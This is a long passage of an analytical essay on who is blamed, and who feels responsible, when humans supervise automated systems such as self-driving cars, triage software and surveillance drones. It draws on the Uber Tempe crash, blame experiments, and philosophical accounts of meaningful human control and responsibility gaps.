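Vasquez was sentenced more than five years after the Tempe crash. She admitted a felony that a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Uber suspended her after the crash and laid her off after it closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. By December 2018, Uber was testing again in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car and a maximum speed of 25 mph. According to Longreads' *I'm the Operator* (2022), Lauren Smiley's WIRED feature about Vasquez describes the personal toll and how powerful interests shaped what happened to her.

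An operator may also suffer moral injury, psychologists' term for lasting distress after doing, or failing to prevent, something that violates one's own moral beliefs. The distress may continue even if a court or inquiry later decides that the operator could not have prevented the harm. The human moral decision maker pattern could make the distress worse, because the operator knows in advance that they will have to answer for any decision they miss. If a drone warns an innocent man and he panics, runs into traffic and dies, the operator already has a reason to think that his death is their fault.

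Operators who believe they were at fault may also not use their legal rights, as Elish points out, and so may give up claims against others. A company can use their admissions too. Tesla's statement on the Florida crash said that the driver had "admitted and accepted responsibility" from the first day, and presented this as a reason why the case was not about Autopilot. But a decent person may well feel responsible for a death to which others also contributed, so the feeling does not show that the person was solely responsible.

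People notice when an operator fails to correct a machine much more than when the operator succeeds. Uber's test cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, which the software was poorly prepared to handle. The operators probably had to step in sometimes. Whenever they prevented an accident, anyone who judged the car by its accidents would have credited the car.

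Uber asked operators to record takeovers on the tablet, but as information for developing the software. A successful correction could even look bad in the accident record. The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in automated mode. The test car hit something in only two of them. In one of those two, the operator hit a parked car after taking control to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had entered the lane. This is recorded as a crash, although the operator may have prevented a much worse one.

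Other drivers can also be blamed for a machine's behavior. In 25 of the 37 cases, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. Elish noticed a similar pattern in the accident reports for Google's self-driving cars. Those reports mostly attributed the accidents to human drivers, but she suggests that the cars may have braked or hesitated unexpectedly. Rear-end collisions are common in city traffic, so the figures do not establish that the cars' behavior contributed. Investigators who considered only which vehicle hit the other would not find out whether it did.

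### When the operator was careless

The most obvious objection to Elish's idea is that some operators deserve blame. Uber's training covered its ban on phone use, and operators who broke the ban risked dismissal. Smiley writes in *I'm the Operator*, reprinted by True Story Award, that on the night of the crash Vasquez drove past a poster in the company garage of a driver looking at a phone, with the warning "It Can Wait". Treating her only as a victim of bad design would leave out her choices and Herzberg's death.

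Elish published her article before the NTSB's final report, when it was less clear what Vasquez had been looking at, but her argument does not depend on the operator's innocence. She writes that the operators at Three Mile Island "without a doubt" contributed to the accident, and she considers it reasonable to hold people accountable, since a machine cannot answer to society. She claims that attention to the operator's actions hides other people who had as much control or more. Proof that an operator was careless does not refute this, because it does not show what those other people did.

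Vasquez's carelessness reflects partly on Uber. The company could have foreseen it, although that does not excuse her. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule and dismissed nine of them, so it knew that operators used their phones. During the same period, it removed the second person from the car. A camera filmed Vasquez throughout her shifts, but investigators found no sign that anyone at the company had reviewed her recordings before the crash. Supervisors said they rarely checked the videos, usually only after someone reported a possible violation.

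The objection does expose a weakness in the concept. If a moral crumple zone is any operator who is blamed when others share the responsibility, nearly every accident with a complex machine contains one. Elish's definition is narrower, because it requires that the operator had limited control and that people misattributed responsibility to them. Applying it requires deciding how much control the operator had and how much blame would have been fair. At Three Mile Island, the false reading is a strong reason to think the operators were blamed too much. In Tempe, it is easier to argue that Uber received too little blame than that Vasquez should have received none.

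Elish describes a few well-known accidents and quotes headlines about them, mostly from the American press. These cases show how an operator can come to be blamed, but she chose them to illustrate her idea, so they cannot show how often this happens or whether people would have blamed an operator less if no machine had been involved. Survey experiments can test the latter by changing one detail of an accident at a time.

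## What experiments show about who is blamed and who feels responsible

Researchers who study blame usually show people a vignette, a short description of an invented event, and ask how much each party is to blame. They change one detail between versions, such as whether a person or a computer was driving, and compare the answers. Participants know that nobody really died, and they judge without the news coverage and legal arguments that follow a real accident. But the researchers decide what each party did, so they can tell whether people react to the operator's role or to carelessness.

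### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and Bonnefon, 2020) uses hypothetical crashes of a car with two drivers. The main driver steers, and the standby driver watches and should step in if the main driver makes an error. Either driver can be a person or a machine. A machine with a person on standby corresponds roughly to Tesla's Autopilot.

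In one story, the main driver stays on course to hit a pedestrian, the standby driver does nothing, and the pedestrian dies. Both drivers have made a mistake. In another, the main driver is on a safe course and the standby driver swerves into the pedestrian, so only the standby driver has made a mistake. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death.

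When only one driver had made a mistake, people blamed that driver, whether it was a human or a machine. In the first study, the driver at fault scored 64 points higher for blame than the other driver. When both had made a mistake, people blamed the human more than the machine, by about 17 points.

This gap seems to arise because people blame a machine less when it has a human partner. When both drivers were machines, their average blame score was 68. A machine with a person on standby scored 57 for the same mistake. In the second study, a machine driving alone scored 76, and one with a person on standby scored 60. Adding a supervisor who failed to act therefore reduced the machine's blame by 11 to 16 points, much as Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone would predict.

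The gap between human and machine varied greatly across the five studies, however.

| Study | Participants who judged shared control | Story | Extra blame for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 online workers | A pedestrian dies | 17 points |
| 2 | 382 online workers | A pedestrian dies | 17 points |
| 3 | 389 online workers | The car must hit either one pedestrian or five | 4 points |
| 4 | 375 online workers | A pedestrian dies, told as a news report | 11 points |
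| 5 | 2,000 people representative of the US population | A pedestrian dies, told as a news report | 3 points |

The last two studies used the same stories and took place only two months apart, so the drop from 11 points to 3 is probably due mostly to differences between the participants. The median age was 32 or 33 in the first two studies and 49 in the representative sample. More than half of the participants in the first two studies had a degree, compared with 30% in the representative sample. Participants in the representative sample blamed both the human and the machine heavily, giving them scores between 65 and 70.

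Awad and colleagues warn that juries may not hold manufacturers responsible enough when a driver has also made a mistake, and suggest federal safety rules as a remedy. A 3-point gap among the general public gives this warning little support. The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size, since people blamed the human more in all five studies.

### When the driver has little chance to react

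A standby driver may be watching and still have too little time to act. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) write in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* that earlier studies had not explicitly considered whether the driver could have prevented the crash. They recruited 250 people with driving licences and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read one of five stories in which a car has driven itself for a long time without trouble. The car then encounters a situation it does not recognise and signals the driver to take over at once. The driver fails to do so, and the car crashes.

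In one version, the driver has been watching the road attentively. In two others, the driver is looking for a podcast or reading the news on the car's screen. In the remaining two, the driver's mind has wandered to dinner or holiday plans, a kind of distraction that drivers don't choose.

Participants held the driver mainly responsible in every version. In the researchers' statistical model, scores were about 65 points lower for the car than for the driver, and about 56 points lower for the manufacturer. Participants blamed a driver whose mind had wandered as much as one who had chosen to read, and they did not blame the car or its manufacturer any more when the driver was distracted.

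Participants understood that distraction made it harder to take over. The statistical model's coefficients imply that they rated an attentive driver's ability to take control at roughly 75 out of 100 and a distracted driver's at roughly 40. Yet they held the distracted driver more responsible, and their ratings of ability had no detectable separate effect on how much responsibility they assigned.

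The claim in the paper's full title that drivers "cannot reasonably avoid" these crashes is the researchers' judgement, based on studies of how badly people supervise automation. They did not tell participants about this evidence. Someone who thinks the driver could have stayed alert may accept that a daydreaming driver had little control and still blame the driver for losing it. Many participants explained their ratings this way, writing that by using the car, the driver had agreed to supervise it, or that the driver should have expected it might fail.

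This explanation does not cover the attentive driver, whom participants still held mainly responsible despite supervising the car as required. Participants may have assumed that a driver who was watching the road and still crashed must have reacted badly. Most had little experience to judge by, since 201 of the 250 people recruited had rarely or never driven a partially automated car.

Beckers and colleagues also cite studies in which people read about crashes involving cars with no steering wheel, pedals or other means of overriding the machine. These readers blamed the vehicle or its manufacturer instead. People therefore seem to care more about whether an override exists than whether anybody could have used it in time. If the same is true of other machines, a drone operator with a stop button may be blamed even if the drone usually acts before the operator can press it.

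### When supervision reduces blame

In other experiments, people seem to blame the human supervisor less. In *When Are Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Agents Faulted for Wrongdoing?*, Shank, DeSanti and Maninger (2019) described four cases based on real events in which an AI system did something that people would consider wrong if a person did it. They varied whether the AI decided alone, a person decided alone, a person monitored the AI, or the AI made a recommendation to a person. Participants found less fault with a person who monitored the AI than with one who decided alone or received a recommendation.

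This result is compatible with the driving studies because they made a different comparison. Awad and colleagues compared a person with a machine in the same crash, while Shank and colleagues compared a person who monitors with a person who decides alone. A monitor can be blamed less than a lone decision-maker and still be blamed more than the machine. Shank and colleagues also found that people faulted the AI less than the human in both kinds of joint decision.

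The two studies do differ in their results for the machine. In the car stories, a machine received less blame when it shared control with a person, whereas in the study by Shank and colleagues, the AI's share of the fault was about the same whether or not a person was involved. One possible reason is that participants in the car studies rated only the two drivers, or the human driver and a single representative of the machine. Their score for the car may have included blame they would have given to its maker if asked about both.

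Shank and colleagues warn that people might use an AI as a scapegoat for their own moral failings, which is the opposite of the danger in Elish's cases. A manager who wants to make an unpopular decision could have an AI make it and then claim to have only monitored the process. Awad and colleagues similarly suggest that drivers might learn not to correct a machine's mistakes, so that the blame falls on the machine. A drone operator who was unsure about profiling someone might have the same reason to let the drone continue.

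*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies in which a total of 628 participants judged stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. In the stories, people and machines acted independently of each other. Participants gave more blame to whichever party had violated a norm, and the effect was about as strong for machines as for people. In the third study, blame for one party also reduced blame for the other. Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold machines to the same moral standards as humans when the machines seem autonomous.

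This apparently fair treatment may be little help to someone who supervises a machine. If a drone wrongly warns an innocent man, the drone has made one mistake, and an operator who failed to stop it has made another. Under the human moral decision maker pattern, each of the drone's moral mistakes can therefore also look like a violation by the operator. People who blame only those who violate a norm would still blame the operator, unless they knew nobody could have stopped the drone in time.

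### A patient's death in a hospital

Designers, managers and buyers can also contribute to a machine's mistake. *In the loop, out of sync*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, describes two experiments with 780 participants in all. In the experiments' stories, an AI triage system misclassifies a hospital patient, who dies a preventable death. Participants judged the responsibility of the AI, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it.

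The first experiment, with 260 people, varied how closely the nurse was involved. She had to authorise each of the system's decisions, could intervene when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. Participants judged her almost the same in the first two cases, although a nurse who authorises each decision has a clearer opportunity to stop a mistake than one who has to notice it herself. The drone operator in the human moral decision maker pattern resembles the nurse who intervenes only when necessary, so people might blame this operator as much as one who had explicitly approved the drone's action.

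When the nurse had no control, her rating differed from those in the other two cases by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large effect, and the ratings of the IT staff and the board differed by more than 0.73. Presumably people blamed the nurse less and the others more. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports this pattern. Participants thought that the supervisor of a supervised AI was more responsible, and deserved more punishment, than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. They thought the opposite about everyone else associated with the AI.

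The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met the two requirements of meaningful human control: it must respond to moral reasons, and its actions must trace back to a person who understands it. When the system failed these requirements, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more, but they did not blame the nurse any less. Their blame for the AI did not change either.

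*How Humans Judge Machines* similarly reports that delegating work to AI tends to concentrate responsibility further up the chain of command. In the hospital study, however, this shift was modest. Leaving aside the effect of the nurse's role, the quality of the design explained about 2% of the variation in blame for the IT staff and about 3% for the board.

Whether blaming the board helps the nurse may depend on how people measure blame. Suppose people rate the nurse's blame at 60 out of 100 and the board's at 30, and a bad design raises the board's rating to 60. The nurse's rating stays the same, but her share of their combined blame falls from two thirds to a half. A jury that divides responsibility into percentages, as the one in Miami did, might therefore reduce her share of the damages. A manager deciding whether to dismiss her does not have to divide the blame, and could hold her just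 as responsible as before.

### What the disagreement comes down to

The experiments mostly ask different questions about blame, and several of their findings can be true at once.

| Study | The person's role | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | Shares control of a car | A person and a machine that both make a mistake | The person receives more blame |
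| Beckers and colleagues | Supervises a car and fails to take over | The driver, the car and its manufacturer | The driver receives far more blame, even when less able to act |
| Shank and colleagues | Monitors an AI | A person who monitors and a person who decides alone | The monitor receives less blame |
| Meier and colleagues | Acts independently of a machine | Parties that do and do not violate a norm | The violator receives more blame, whether human or machine |
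| *In the loop, out of sync* | Operates a triage system | Well-designed and badly designed systems | Bad design adds blame for others and removes none from the nurse |

Someone who supervises a machine may thus receive less blame than someone who decides alone, but more than the machine. The clearest remaining conflict between the studies is over whether blaming one party reduces the blame on another. Meier and colleagues found that it does, but it did not for the nurse or the distracted drivers. This is probably because Meier and colleagues varied whether each party had violated a norm. In the hospital study, the quality of the design varied, but the nurse failed to prevent the death in either case. People may not excuse someone who seems to have failed at their own job when they learn that somebody else was also at fault.

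No study in the table fully tests the operator's position. An operator under the human moral decision maker pattern may have to watch forty drones, with no alert when a moral decision arises and only seconds to act. The drivers and the nurse each had a single machine. People might be more lenient if they knew about the operator's workload, but the participants who recognised that distracted drivers were less able to act still blamed them, which gives some reason for doubt.

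### Choice and felt responsibility

In the triage experiments, the health professionals felt least responsible when the agent made all the decisions. *Check the box!*, a study of personnel selection, describes a possible reason, which is that people who share a task with an automatic system may unconsciously pass some of their responsibility to it, as they do with human co-workers. The study also distinguishes responsibility, which people can take on themselves, from accountability, the obligation to justify a decision, which an organisation can impose.

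*Don't blame me* tested whether having a choice affects how responsible an operator feels. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) describes the same experiment more fully. The analysis included 274 people, who each watched ten 40-second videos of a simulated delivery drone. Near the end of each flight, a signal warned of a danger such as strong wind or a low battery. Ten seconds later, six possible actions appeared, such as flying higher or landing immediately, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one.

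One group could choose any of the six actions. For the other groups, a simulated AI greyed out some actions, leaving four, two or one. On each of the first nine flights, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI never greyed it out. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants had a crash to judge.

Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone". Those with one option felt clearly less responsible than every other group. They also saw a weaker connection between their actions and the crash and felt they knew less about why it happened. Participants with two options felt about as responsible as those with six, though with roughly 70 people in each group, the study could have missed a small difference between them.

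Participants with one option also made more accurate decisions on the first nine flights, but only because the experiment was designed so that this option was always correct. It therefore does not show that restricting choice improves decisions when an AI can be wrong. If the AI greyed out the right action and left a wrong one, the operator could only reject what remained. Participants deliberately rejected every available action in fewer than one in 50 decisions, but they had little reason to reject because doing so could not save the drone.

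Participants with two options were not significantly more accurate than those with six, so the results do not show that offering two options gives an organisation both fewer dangerous choices and a person who still feels responsible. The coefficients reported by Faas and colleagues imply that people with two options were right about half the time on the first flight, no better than guessing, and about 70% of the time on the fifth. Felt responsibility is thus a poor sign that somebody is making good decisions. *Don't blame me* warns that designers might offer operators meaningless alternatives to preserve the appearance of a choice.

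No participant could have prevented the drone's final crash, yet those with six options felt more responsible than those with one. Participants' sense of responsibility seems to have depended on how much choice they appeared to have, and those with several plausible options had reason to think that another one would have worked.

Participants with one option also felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful. These differences grew over the experiment, which typically lasted about 40 minutes. Participants with one option found the task less demanding than those with four or six options did, and reported about the same motivation. Among participants who had a choice, each extra point of perceived autonomy on a seven-point scale was associated with about 5 percentage points higher accuracy. A sense of autonomy may help people decide well, but people may also feel more autonomous after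 saving several drones.

The measure of responsibility does not show why participants disagreed with "I was responsible for the crash". They may have thought that they did not cause it or that they did nothing wrong. The questionnaire also asked whether participants were to blame and should be punished, but *Don't blame me* does not report the answers. The paper is also inconsistent about the AI. Its abstract says that judgements of the AI's responsibility did not change between groups, but its results report a significant difference between participants with one option and those with six.

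*The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes a study of aircraft supervision which suggests that people can lose their sense of control gradually, starting before they run out of alternatives. Participants changed an aircraft's course to avoid a conflict, using a simulator that automated varying amounts of the work. They then estimated the time between pressing a button and seeing the result. People tend to perceive this interval as shorter when they feel that they produced the result. As automation increased, the estimates gradually became longer.

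The drone experiment may have found a sharper break because participants with two options still chose the action themselves, whereas the automation in the aircraft task progressively took over choosing and carrying out course changes. The aircraft study also measured an indirect sign of agency, not responsibility. A person can feel that their button press made an aircraft turn without feeling responsible for the decision to turn it.

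### When blame and felt responsibility diverge

An operator may therefore feel little responsibility for an outcome that others blame them for. Suppose a drone's software greys out every option except "warn this person", and the operator presses the button. The man who receives the warning is innocent, but he panics and runs into traffic. The drone experiment suggests that the operator would feel less responsible than if the screen had offered a second action. The hospital study suggests that other people would blame the operator as the person who authorised the warning.

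This is an inference from separate experiments. None of the vignettes told participants that the operator had only one option, and people might be more forgiving if they knew. People do blame the driver less when a car has no override. The greyed-out screen is a harder case because the operator still pressed something, and a report that mentioned only the approval would make it look as if the operator had more choice than they did.

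People can also feel responsible when others would not blame them. Participants with six options felt responsible for a crash, though an investigator who knew the facts might not blame them at all.

There is some evidence that people who have done a task judge others as they judge themselves. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports an experiment in which about 30 participants made decisions with the help of an automated system. They rated another person's responsibility in the same situation much like their own. With a more accurate system, the average rating of the other person's responsibility fell from 5.2 to 4.0. Most participants in the study of distracted drivers had hardly used the technology they were judging, so part of the mismatch may arise because onlookers do not know what the job is like.

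None of the blame experiments measured how responsible the person in the role felt, and the drone experiment did not measure whom outsiders blamed. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) comes closest to a direct comparison. In each pair of participants, one person worked with an automated system while the other watched, and the researchers compared how the two assessed the worker's responsibility. But they asked about causal responsibility, meaning how far the worker had brought about the outcome, not about blame for a harm. A nurse could agree with an onlooker that her approval led to a patient's death and still blame the board that bought the system.

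## When the person deserves the blame

Participants in the blame experiments held even an attentive driver mainly responsible for a crash the driver could hardly have prevented. Surveys can show that people judge this way, but not whether they are right, because that depends on what a person must be able to do and know to deserve blame.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers commonly say that people are morally responsible for what happened only if they had control over it and knew enough about what they were doing. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) combines these conditions, holding that people are responsible for an action only if they know the particular facts surrounding it, can decide freely, and can choose among suitable alternatives based on those facts.

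People are sometimes at fault for failing these conditions. Devitt (2022), who writes about civilians harmed by military teams of people and AI, holds that ignorance does not excuse people who kept themselves from being informed. She calls people reckless if they can foresee a harm and do nothing to prevent it, and negligent if they never consider a harm that was probable.

Control is harder to define. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from an account by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who call the relevant kind "guidance control". A person has guidance control over an action when it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may recognise that a stranger in the street needs help but be unable to leave the house. They lack guidance control because they cannot act on the reason they recognise. Someone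 who settles an important matter by tossing a coin does have guidance control, and cannot blame the coin, because they chose to rely on it. An operator who decides to approve whatever a machine proposes has arguably done much the same.

### Four operators

In the case of the innocent man who panics at a drone's warning, runs into traffic and dies, how much blame the operator deserves depends on what happened beforehand.

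If an operator was clearly warned that the drone had mistaken a man for someone else, and had time to stop it but let it continue, they had both control and knowledge. They are to blame unless they had a good reason to disregard the warning.

A person can have good reason to ignore a warning, because many warnings are false. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, discuss the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to a trader's unauthorised deals in 2011. The bank had failed to act on a warning from its own systems, and its chief executive and two other senior managers resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether people should always have to resign in such a case, and calculate that, in one example, ignoring a correct alarm was the right decision.

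Applied to drones, their example might go like this. One in five of the people a drone examines is armed. The software flags 69% of armed people and 7% of unarmed people, so a flagged person has a 72% chance of being armed. But the operator has a good view of this particular man, and that view alone suggests only a 1% chance that he is armed. Combining the two pieces of evidence gives 8%. Leaving him alone is clearly the better choice, even if missing an armed person is twice as bad as warning an innocent one. In 8% of such cases the man will turn out to be armed, and an inquiry that knew only that the software was right might well call the operator negligent.

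By contrast, an overloaded operator who was dealing with another drone and never noticed this one lacked the knowledge they needed to stop it, and the stop button gave them little control because they had no reason to press it. In the queueing example, an operator with 18 drones makes 72% of decisions too late even without taking a break, so a late decision alone does not show carelessness. The excuse is weaker if the operator caused the overload, perhaps by taking on extra drones to finish a shift early, or if they were reading private messages. But if the operator reading messages was already so far behind that an attentive person would also have missed this drone, the man would have died anyway.

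Besides the familiar "bad apples" who commit crimes and "mad apples" who have lost the ability to judge, Devitt describes "cooked apples", good soldiers whom a military has put in an untenable position. She draws on Neta Crawford's argument that militaries tend to blame individuals for disproportionate harm to civilians, when much of it results from rules of engagement and standard procedures. An organisation that gives each operator forty drones can likewise predict that operators will miss decisions, though not which ones. Whoever chose that number may have had more relevant knowledge and more control than the operator.

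Sometimes a drone's software lets the operator select only one option, "warn this person". Whether the operator has control then depends on what happens if they refuse. If the drone leaves the person alone unless someone presses the button, the operator has a real choice. If the drone will warn the person in ten seconds anyway, pressing the button changes nothing. The operator may also lack knowledge, because the screen does not explain why the software removed the other options.

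*Don't blame me*, the drone study that varied the number of options, argues that it would be unreasonable to hold people responsible if an AI left them one suitable and one unsuitable action. This seems too lenient when the operator can easily tell which is which. The argument is much stronger when the two look alike or the operator has too little time to compare them.

Having no alternative does not always excuse a person either. Matthias requires a set of alternatives for responsibility, but Fischer and Ravizza do not. They ask how a person's way of deciding would respond to different reasons, not whether the person could have brought about a different outcome. Suppose an operator is glad to press the only available button because they dislike people who look like this man, and would have pressed it whatever else the screen offered. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, the operator may well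 deserve blame for the warning.

Finally, an operator may have accepted a role they knew to be unworkable. At the moment of the accident they have the same excuse as any overloaded operator, but their own earlier choice put them in that position. Philosophers compare such cases to drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to react when a child runs into the road, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving.

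Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that before entering a cockpit, pilots should check whether its systems will let them do what they ought to do, or have somebody check for them. A pilot who neglects this and is later "locked in" by the system may be responsible for a collision that they could no longer avoid. But pilots have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, so designers have a duty to make such checks possible. A new drone operator may only be able to find out by trying that forty drones are too many. After three weeks the operator knows this, and is more open to blame for carrying on without telling anyone.

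The comparison with drunk driving leaves out the person who offered the role. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a well-known story in which a captain tells a man called Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, and threatens to shoot them all if he refuses. The philosopher Frances Kamm traces responsibility back to the captain, who created the dilemma. A manager creates a milder dilemma by telling an operator that the forty drones will fly tonight regardless, and that a less experienced colleague will supervise them if the operator refuses. Accepting may then be the best choice. An operator who accepts, reports the problem and does their best deserves little blame for what they miss, while one who conceals the problem to keep a bonus deserves much more.

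### Tracking and tracing

A person deserves blame only if they had control and knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt these conditions to a whole system, including its operators, designers and machines. They call the adapted conditions tracking and tracing, and consider both necessary for meaningful human control.

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that matter for those reasons. It must be able to behave differently when those reasons or facts are different, so good results alone are not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It classified new pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a drone that picks out people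 who stand still outside a shop at night might catch thieves for months and then profile a woman waiting for a lift.

A system under meaningful control can track the reasons of its designers or of lawmakers instead of its operator's, and those reasons need not be good. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war, and deliberately uses it for an unlawful attack, has meaningful control over it and is therefore clearly to blame.

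The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to be in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. In an example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, no one meets both requirements. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' concern, while the commanders know that they are responsible but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training.

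A system can therefore have a named human in charge and fail both the tracking and tracing conditions. Suppose an operator has orders to look for threatening behaviour, but the drones' software responds to people standing still. The tracking condition applies to the operator and the drones together, so the operator could in principle satisfy it by stopping every mistaken profile in time. But with forty drones, most profiling happens before the operator looks, so the team's actions depend on who is standing still. The operator expects to answer for mistakes but believes, after a short course, that the drones recognise threats. The engineers know they don't, but regard mistakes as the operator's responsibility. Tracking fails because of how the drones select people, and tracing fails because nobody both understands the drones and expects to answer for them.

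Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is "arguably a responsibility gap" in the case of the programmers and commanders. This may be too quick. The programmers could have found out whether the commanders understood the weapon, and whoever cut the training could have foreseen the result. Each may be negligent even though neither meets the tracing condition. The condition is more convincing as a way to prevent harm, which is also how Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mainly defend it. Someone who understands the machine and expects to answer for it has the ability and a reason to act before anything goes wrong.

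### Scapegoats and responsibility gaps

A scapegoat receives more blame than their control and knowledge justify, whereas a responsibility gap leaves nobody to blame. Matthias introduces the gap with the example of a vehicle on Mars that a technician steers from Earth. The vehicle falls into a hole because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive and a sandstorm blocks the view. Nobody would blame the technician. Society treats the loss as an accident and shares the cost.

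Matthias then supposes that the vehicle steers itself and learns from experience which kinds of ground are easy to cross. It falls into a hole again. The technician gave no command, and the programmer can reply that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle's decision depended on what it had learned on Mars. Matthias argues that as machines like this become more common, they will cause more harms that nobody had enough control over to be responsible for. He considers it unrealistic to stop using them.

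Others draw the opposite conclusion about weapons. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would normally count as a war crime. The designers built the weapon to choose for itself, the commanding officer did not make its choice, and people cannot meaningfully blame or punish the weapon. Sparrow argues that someone must be responsible for killing in war, so it is wrong to use weapons that leave nobody responsible.

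A seemingly simpler solution is to name a final decision-maker. Matthias considers this in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer. One could insist that a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but the software was meant for places that have no such expert. If every machine could have one, he writes, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". He exaggerates, since a machine can save experts time even if they check its work. But it does so by letting them spend less time on each case. An organisation that uses drones because it has too few people to watch every street also has too few to check every decision the drones make.

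Naming an operator as the final decision-maker can turn a responsibility gap into scapegoating. Suppose a drone profiles someone in a way that neither its designers nor its operator could have foreseen or stopped. Without a named decision-maker, an inquiry would find nobody to blame. Naming the operator would give the inquiry someone to blame, but the operator would be no more able to foresee or stop the profiling. The gap would still be there, but harder to see. Naming a person does close the gap if the organisation also gives them the time, information and authority to prevent the harm.

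Someone may still be to blame in what looks like a responsibility gap. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer who could not have predicted what a learning lift would do might still be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. Similarly, an organisation that could not foresee a drone's particular mistake may still be to blame for flying drones that it knew would make such mistakes. Van Diggelen and colleagues mention an analysis that divides the decisions behind an attack into 24 stages, from the choice to go to war to the attack itself. With so many people involved, it may be impossible to attribute the outcome to any one of them, which ethicists call the problem of many hands. The blame is then spread among many people rather than absent, though this is easy to mistake for a responsibility gap.

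### Taking responsibility in advance

The strongest defence of the arrangement is that people can accept responsibility in advance. A ship's captain answers for a grounding even if another officer was on watch, and a surgeon answers for an operation in which others took part. They accept this with the job, and many people would think less of a captain who used being asleep as an excuse. Some philosophers have proposed that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility for an autonomous weapon in the same way, even if this prior agreement were their only connection to what it did.

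The advantages of this practice are that victims and their families know whom to ask for an explanation, and the person who must give it has a reason to take care. A captain who expects to answer for the crew's mistakes will want to know whether the crew is competent. A final decision-maker who expects to answer for the drones has the same reason to test them, insist on training and refuse to fly them in a crowded square.

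Accepting responsibility depends on knowing what one is accepting. Matthias points out that the operator of an ordinary machine becomes responsible by using it as its manual prescribes. The manual gives the operator control because it specifies what the machine will do. Someone who uses a candle normally and burns down their house is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not expected to explode. No manual can specify in the same way what a machine will do after it has learned from experience, so an operator who accepts responsibility for such a machine does so without the same knowledge of what it will do.

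One reply to the defence is that operators often consent under pressure. A captain has high status and can refuse to sail, but an operator on a night shift may have to accept responsibility for forty drones or lose the job. This reply is strong for employees who have few alternatives, and weaker for well-paid professionals who could work elsewhere. Even where it holds, someone can still take responsibility by role, but the operator may be the wrong person to do so. If a promise to take responsibility is credible because the person making it has high standing, the commander or director who decided to use the drones should make it.

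The more damaging reply is that operators, unlike captains and surgeons, may have authority without the ability to prevent harm. A captain can delay a departure or replace an officer, and a surgeon can postpone an operation. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) describe three ways in which a person's duties can exceed their influence. The organisation may give someone a role without the authority to carry it out, which researchers call a responsibility-authority double bind. A person may have the authority but be unable to follow what the machine is doing. Or they may be free to overrule the machine at any time, but their actions hardly change how often things go wrong. A person can agree to pay for a harm, but no agreement can remove these limits on their ability to prevent it.

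Lack of ability also weakens the argument that people will take more care if they are named as responsible. The prospect of blame may make an idle operator more attentive, but it can't help one who is already working as fast as possible. Douer and Meyer expect that people who contribute little to an advanced system will either lose motivation or interfere more than they should, and that either response will probably make the system perform worse. An operator who fears blame might halt drones whenever in doubt, even when someone on the ground needs help. Managers who expect the operator to take the blame also have less reason to reduce the number of drones, which only they can do.

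The defence shows that a person who accepts a role can take on a duty to explain what happened, apologise and help put it right. A captain can owe all this to the passengers without having done anything wrong. But the defence largely fails to justify blame, because blame is for carelessness or worse, and accepting the role does not make the captain careless. An organisation may therefore fairly ask its final decision-maker to answer for what the drones do, so long as nobody treats that answer as an admission of fault.

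### Measuring what the person contributes

An organisation that wants to know whether its final decision-maker has any real influence can estimate it from past decisions. Douer and Meyer's model defines a person's causal responsibility as their unique share in determining what the person and the machine do together. When the person has the final word, the definition is:

responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

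X is the person's action, Y is the machine's output, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. H(X) is an observer's uncertainty about what the person will do, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains after the observer learns the machine's output. The score is therefore the share of the original uncertainty that remains.

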